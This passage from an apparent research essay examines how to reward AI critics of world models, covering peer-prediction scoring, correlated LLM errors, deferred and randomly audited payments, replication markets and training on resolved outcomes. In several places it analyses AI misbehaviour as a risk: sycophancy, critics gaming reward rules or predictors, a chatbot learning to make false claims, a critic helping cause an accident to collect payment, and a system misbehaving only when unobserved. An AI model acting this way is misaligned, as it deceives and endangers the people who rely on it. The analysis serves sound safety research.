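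Three models of about 7 billion parameters adjusted their judgements to increase their reward under this rule, without retraining. Their majority vote reached 87% on hard school science questions and 71% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78% and 60% for the best alternative method. Some of the gain came from weak models catching up, since the best single model had already scored 83% and 63% on these tests. On graduate-level questions, the vote reached only 23%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

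Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. They sampled 64 answers to each question from a 3-billion-parameter model and scored them against one another. After training, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training on correct answers had about the same effect.

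The results were much weaker for three of the four other models. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full rule, even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer a model gives, and this result is unexplained. Mytsyk and colleagues note that the reward would preserve any errors in a model's beliefs. A critic that sincerely thinks the generators fail independently would presumably learn to keep saying so under pressure.

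### Copies that share a mistake

Someone rewarding critiques might run thousands of copies of one good critic and score them against each other. Rules that reward agreement beyond chance would then reward the copies for a shared mistake as well as for a shared discovery.

Suppose the copies object to every assumption whose code comment is longer than ten words, and that this covers half of all assumptions, sound or not. The copies always agree, so *ad* − *bc* averages 22.5 over a batch of ten. Two honest critics with independent evidence and the error rates used earlier would average about 11, even if half the assumptions were unjustified. Multiplying the results of two batches gives the copies about four times the honest critics' reward.

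Chen and colleagues assume this kind of dependence is absent. They argue that their models' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately. This is unconvincing because separate AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models with no publicly known connection that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so the problem may get worse as critics improve.

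In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%, but a rule that rewards agreement would often have penalised the model that gave the correct answer.

Repeated answers from one model can share errors too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model with three extra answers each from the same model. All three extra answers supported the mistake in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases.

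The Bayesian truth serum is somewhat safer against arbitrary shared habits. If every copy bases its answer on the comment's length and correctly predicts that the others will too, no answer is surprisingly common and every copy earns zero. But Mytsyk and colleagues point out that if a group converges on one answer before its predictions adjust, that answer looks surprisingly common and earns a reward. Two of their training runs collapsed onto a single answer, one of them with the reward for accurate predictions switched off.

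Training also weakens the equilibrium guarantees. Under those guarantees, one critic can't gain by lying while the others stay honest, but updating a shared model changes every copy at once. Qiu and colleagues found a related problem with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert. Honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Scoring with a much smaller expert was more resistant to this problem.

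A payer can reduce the overlap by using critics from different developers and giving them different documents to read, but the critics will still share some mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions, out of 198, on which a whole panel of models agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all relied on the same convention, rule of thumb or, in a physics problem about a particle accelerator, modelling assumption. Critics could make a similar shared error and unanimously approve the generator model, and each would be paid for agreeing with the rest.

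## Holding payment until a flaw is confirmed

With a deferred reward, the payer records a critic's objection now and pays only if later evidence confirms it. Critics that unanimously approved the hospital's generator model, for example, would earn nothing for agreeing while the payer waited to see whether both generators failed together. A critic that objects doesn't have to supply a counterexample or persuade a judge, but it has to wait for payment, possibly for years, and AI critics are badly suited to waiting.

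### Terms of the contract

The payer and the critic need to settle five things in advance:

1. **The claim.** The critic files a dated statement that a stranger could check years later. "The failures aren't independent" is too vague. "Both generators will fail on the same storm day within five years, with the fuel in both tanks below −10 °C" would do.
2. **The money.** The payer puts the reward in an account that it can't empty. The Future Fund's prizes vanished with FTX because nobody had done this.
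3. **The events that count.** These might include a double failure in the hospital's log, the same failure at another hospital with the same generators and fuel, or a recall by the manufacturer.
4. **The deadline.** If none of these events has happened by then, the payer gets the money back.
5. **The split.** A rule divides the reward among critics who said similar things.

For structural flaws, the first term is the hardest to meet. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* notes that a single event can rarely settle a scientific hypothesis, and suggests contracts that pay according to which hypothesis best fits an agreed experiment. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, would let judges give partial verdicts, so a claim they find 70% valid pays 70% of the reward.

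The payer can use the market scoring rule to divide the reward according to how far each critic moved the recorded probability. The critic who raised the probability of a double failure to 0.1% would get 68% of the reward, and the critic who then raised it to 0.3% would get 32%.

### How large the reward must be

Suppose a critique costs *C* to produce and has a chance *p* of confirmation, and the payer would pay a reward *R* after *T* years. If the critic discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, it breaks even when

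$$\frac{pR}{(1+r)^T} = C, \quad \text{so} \quad R = \frac{C(1+r)^T}{p}$$

If a critique costs $10,000 to produce and has a 20% chance of being confirmed after five years, then at a 10% discount rate the reward must be about $80,500 (10,000 × 1.61/0.2) for the critic to break even.

The generator critic could easily be in this position. If its theory is right, there is a 26% chance of a double failure within five years, so a critic that is 77% sure of it has about a 20% chance of being confirmed in that time. The low chance matters more than the delay here, because the payment would have to be $50,000 even if it were made immediately. Over longer periods, the delay matters more.

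| Chance of confirmation | Paid after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $22,000 | $32,200 | $135,000 |
| 20% | $55,000 | $80,500 | $336,000 |
| 5% | $220,000 | $322,000 | $1,350,000 |

The payer's expected cost is much lower than these figures suggest, because it usually gets the money back. If its account earns 4% a year, it must set aside about $66,000 today for the $80,500 reward, and its expected cost is about $13,200, including $3,200 for making the critic wait.

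Large rewards also attract guesses. Even if the world model is right, there is a 1% chance of a double failure within five years, so a baseless claim is worth about $500 today if the contract doesn't also require cold fuel. An AI system can write such a claim for a dollar. A filing fee of $550 would make these guesses unprofitable, but the reward would have to rise to about $85,000 to compensate honest critics for the fee.

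### Auditing a few claims at random

The payer can shorten the wait by investigating some claims thoroughly. Suppose engineers could settle the cold-fuel claim in six months, and the critic thinks there is a 70% chance they would uphold it. If the payer audited every claim, a reward of $15,000 would be enough. If it can afford to audit only one claim in ten, it can choose claims at random after the critics have filed and raise the reward tenfold, to $150,000, to make up for the lower chance of an audit.

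With 100 claims like this one, the payer would carry out 10 audits instead of 100. It would expect to pay seven rewards of $150,000 instead of seventy of $15,000, for the same total. The critics' average income wouldn't change, but 93% of claims would earn nothing. An operator with hundreds of claims would hardly notice the difference, while one with a single claim might not want to take part.

Hanson proposed a similar "audit lottery" for bets too small to pay for a judge. In his example, the bets on a question total $10, the judge charges $5, and the rules let the judge take at most 10% of the pot. The organiser gambles the whole $10 for a chance at $50. If the gamble wins, 10% of the pot covers the judge's fee. If it loses, the bets become worthless and nobody needs a verdict.

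The payer can audit dangerous claims more often, as long as every claim has some chance of an audit and the payer divides each reward by that chance. If the base reward is $15,000, a claim with a 50% chance of an audit would earn $30,000 if audited and upheld, and one with a 1% chance would earn $1.5m. The payer must be able to afford the $1.5m, or critics will ignore the promise.

### Selling a claim before it settles

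A market could let critics earn money before the deadline. Traders would buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if later evidence confirms the claim. A critic could buy contracts while they are cheap, publish its reasons, and sell when the price rises.

Hanson imagines a laboratory that spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of a neutrino. It bets on its result before announcing it, sells the bets once others accept the result, and makes $400,000. He also considers Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists took the theory seriously. If a market had existed, Wegener or his children could have sold his bets as opinion shifted, without waiting for a final verdict.

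Outside evidence still settles these contracts, unlike those in a self-resolving market, so someone who holds one at the deadline cares whether the flaw is real. But a critic who can sell next month only has to keep traders convinced until then. The payer could require critics to keep half their contracts until the end, but critics would then have to wait to be paid for that half.

Long delays also distort prices. At a 10% discount rate, a five-year contract with a 20% chance of paying $1 is worth 12 cents today, so someone reading the price as a probability would underestimate the danger. Hanson proposes investing the stakes so that traders earn a return while they wait.

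### Replication markets in science

The closest evidence comes from markets where people bet on whether published experiments would replicate, meaning that other researchers would get the same result with new data. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran the first of these markets on 44 psychology studies. They gave each participant $100 to trade with over two weeks. A contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and nobody could bet on a replication they were working on.

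Researchers completed 41 of the replications, and the final price was on the right side of 50% for 29 of them (71%). The average answer in a survey of the same people was right 58% of the time. Only 16 of the 41 studies replicated, so always predicting failure would have been right 61% of the time, which makes the 71% less impressive than it sounds.

Later rounds had similar results.

| | Replications | Average price | Share that replicated | Correlation between price and outcome |
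|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, 2015 | 41 | 55% | 39% | 0.42 |
| Holzmeister and colleagues, 2024 | 26 | 59% | 54% | 0.51 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026 | 28 | 70% | 57% | 0.43 |

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four early rounds of markets and surveys on whether findings would replicate. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings, compared with 66% for surveys. Traders overestimated the replication rate by 14 percentage points, as Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) note in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. If traders were as optimistic about world models, prices would understate the chance of a flaw.

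The 2024 round is the most useful for a payer because it combined a market with something like a random audit. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) opened trading on 41 studies. They promised to replicate the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the other 17 at random. They multiplied payoffs on the random pair by 8.5, the inverse of each study's chance of selection, because traders would otherwise have ignored any study that seemed unlikely to be chosen. Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 lowest-priced.

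A survey might work nearly as well as a market. In the same project, the average survey answer had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes, compared with 0.51 for the market, and survey answers cost less to collect.

Forecasting can also cover many more claims than anyone could test. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, checked against 37 replications. The market method was right 73% of the time, and a method based on group discussion was right 68% of the time.

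These markets are an easier case than world models. The replications in the first project were due within about two months, and success was roughly as likely as failure. The generator critic, by contrast, is waiting for an event that happens once in 17 years. The traders also judged claims that someone else had chosen, so the results don't show that deferred payment would lead anyone to find a new flaw. Holzmeister and colleagues also acknowledge that a finding can replicate even if the experiment's design is invalid, which is a serious gap when the flaws are structural.

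### Training critics on old outcomes

A critic in training needs its reward within hours or days. Its developer will probably have replaced it several times before a five-year contract settles, and an AI system has no evident use for $80,500. The money could still motivate the company that runs the critic, but the company would need a way to turn a payment that is years away into a training signal.

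The simplest way to reward only confirmed flaws is to train on past cases where the outcome is already known. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a collection of 1,225 withdrawn papers whose authors had said what was wrong with them, with 980 set aside for training and validation. A developer could build a similar collection from engineering models that failed, and reward critics for identifying the flaws using only documents written before the failure.

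The critic must not be able to look up what happened. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from a prediction market. It could search the web during training, but filters restricted it to information from before each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30–40%. The trained model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, at about 5% of the cost.

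Known failures are scarce, so it helps to use each one more than once. *AlphaBet* (2026) scores forecasts made on several earlier dates against the same outcome, which worked better than training on a single date. One generator failure could similarly be used to train on several critiques, based on what engineers knew five years, three years and one year before it.

Past cases are biased, though, because they contain only the flaws that somebody eventually noticed. A critic that correctly identifies a flaw nobody has found would be marked wrong, and would learn to stop reporting flaws of that kind.

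### Waiting a day, or five years

A developer can also store a critic's work and add the reward later. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts. Each evening, three small models predicted the outcomes of 500 events due the next day. The system saved their searches and reasoning, looked up the outcomes 24 hours later, and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days.

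About 36% of the questions had no available answer after a day, and the system discarded them. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. A developer training critics would have to keep checking unresolved claims, because discarding them would remove the flaws that are slow to appear, which deferred rewards are meant to catch.

After five years, the model that wrote the critique may be obsolete, but the developer can still train a newer critic on thousands of old critiques, labelled by whether later evidence confirmed them. This doesn't improve the original critic, but that doesn't matter much if the aim is to have better critics.

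### Predicting the verdict

A faster option is to train a second model to predict whether later evidence will confirm a critique, and to use its predictions as an immediate reward. Several groups have done this with citations, which also take years to arrive.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers to pick the one with more citations. On pairs from 2025, after its training data ended, it picked correctly 83% of the time, up from 72% before training. They then used it to reward another model for proposing research ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, took a similar approach, and the share of their model's ideas rated as impactful in an evaluation rose from 31% to 52%. *ReviewGuard* (2026) comes closer to criticism because it rewards an AI reviewer for ratings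 that match a paper's later citations instead of other reviewers' opinions.

Citations measure popularity as well as quality, and a flawed paper can receive thousands. The new ideas haven't had time to be cited, so the only evidence of improvement is other models' estimates. A critic trained this way may learn to get high scores from the predictor without finding real flaws, just as it might with a judge.

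Predicting whether a claim will hold up seems harder than predicting citations. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability* that several automated systems couldn't tell replicable claims from others. Teams in a public contest in 2025 and 2026 did better, but only after a poor start. They had to improve on a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone can get by always answering 50%.

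- In the first round, none of the 10 teams beat 0.25.
- The organisers then released the first round's outcomes for training. In the second round, all 15 teams beat it.
- In the third round, the claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. Only 8 of 15 teams beat it.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected the earlier replication rate to continue, but the rate had fallen. The last round had only 41 claims, so luck may also have played a part. Still, a payer who uses a predictor should keep auditing a random sample of critiques and retraining the predictor on the results, especially when critics move on to a new kind of world model.

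### Simulated hindsight

Whoever sets the reward could also simulate the future and show the judge the result first. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advise simulated shoppers. When a chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, its ratings rose but shoppers ended up with worse purchases, because it had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had a feature it lacked. When shoppers saw how their purchase turned out before rating the chatbot, both ratings and outcomes improved.

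Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words can't change what the simulator shows. That argument is weaker for critics of world models. If the payer simulates the hospital with the model under criticism, the generators will fail independently in every simulated winter, and the critic's correct objection about cold fuel will seem mistaken. The payer would need a simulator that doesn't share the disputed assumption. If it had one, it could compare the two models directly.

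### Flaws repaired before they could show

Suppose the hospital responds to the cold-fuel warning by switching to winter-grade diesel. The switch prevents the double failures, so the deadline passes without confirmation and the critic loses its reward. A critic that foresees this might describe the flaw too vaguely for anyone to fix it.

If the author changes only the world model, the payer can save the old version and keep comparing it with the log. This doesn't work once the hospital changes the fuel, because the old model's 0.01% may now be correct.

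The contract should therefore also pay the critic if the flaw is repaired. If the critic thinks the hospital has a 70% chance of acting within six months, a payment of $15,000 is enough. To stop authors from fixing a flaw quietly and denying that the critic helped, the payer could treat any change to the disputed lines within a year as a repair.

But a repair doesn't prove that the flaw was real. A cautious hospital might buy better fuel because of a weak argument, so paying for repairs would encourage critics to look for worries that are cheap to act on. Before the hospital drains its tanks, someone could chill a sample of the old diesel to see whether it still flows. The payer could offer a small sum for the repair and the rest if the test confirms the claim. Leaving the old fuel in some hospitals for comparison would give better evidence, but it would be indefensible if patients' lives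 depended on that fuel.

### When confirmation would be the disaster

The payer wanted a warning, but if nobody repairs the flaw, the critic could earn its $80,500 from a power cut that kills patients. A critic built on the same model as the AI system that runs the hospital might even be able to help cause such an accident. The payer should keep critics away from the equipment and refuse to pay if an investigation finds interference.

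After a larger disaster, the payer may be unable to pay. If the payer has only a one in ten chance of surviving with the money, the reward has to be ten times as large. If the disaster would certainly destroy the payer or the critic, no reward is large enough.

A near miss can sometimes confirm a flaw in place of a disaster. One example is a day when fuel pressure drops in both generators but the engines keep running. If the critic is right, this might happen on 3% of storm days, ten times as often as a double failure. The chance of at least one near miss within five years would then be 95%, and the first would come in less than two years on average. For a critic with 77% confidence in the flaw, the overall chance of confirmation rises from 20% to 73%, and the reward required falls from $80,500 to about $22,000.

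A near miss supports only part of the critic's argument, since low pressure may never stop an engine. Critics will also want the contract to list common, harmless events as near misses. The payer could compare the hospital with others that use winter-grade fuel, and accept an event as a near miss only if it is rare at those hospitals. The payer should collect the pressure readings itself, because the author has a reason not to log them.

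Some flaws may produce no near misses. If a world model wrongly assumes that an AI system is trustworthy, and the system would misbehave only once nobody could stop it, the log will show no problems until then. A deferred reward can't help with such a flaw, so the payer would have to judge the critic's argument or stage a test that the system can't distinguish from a real opportunity to misbehave.
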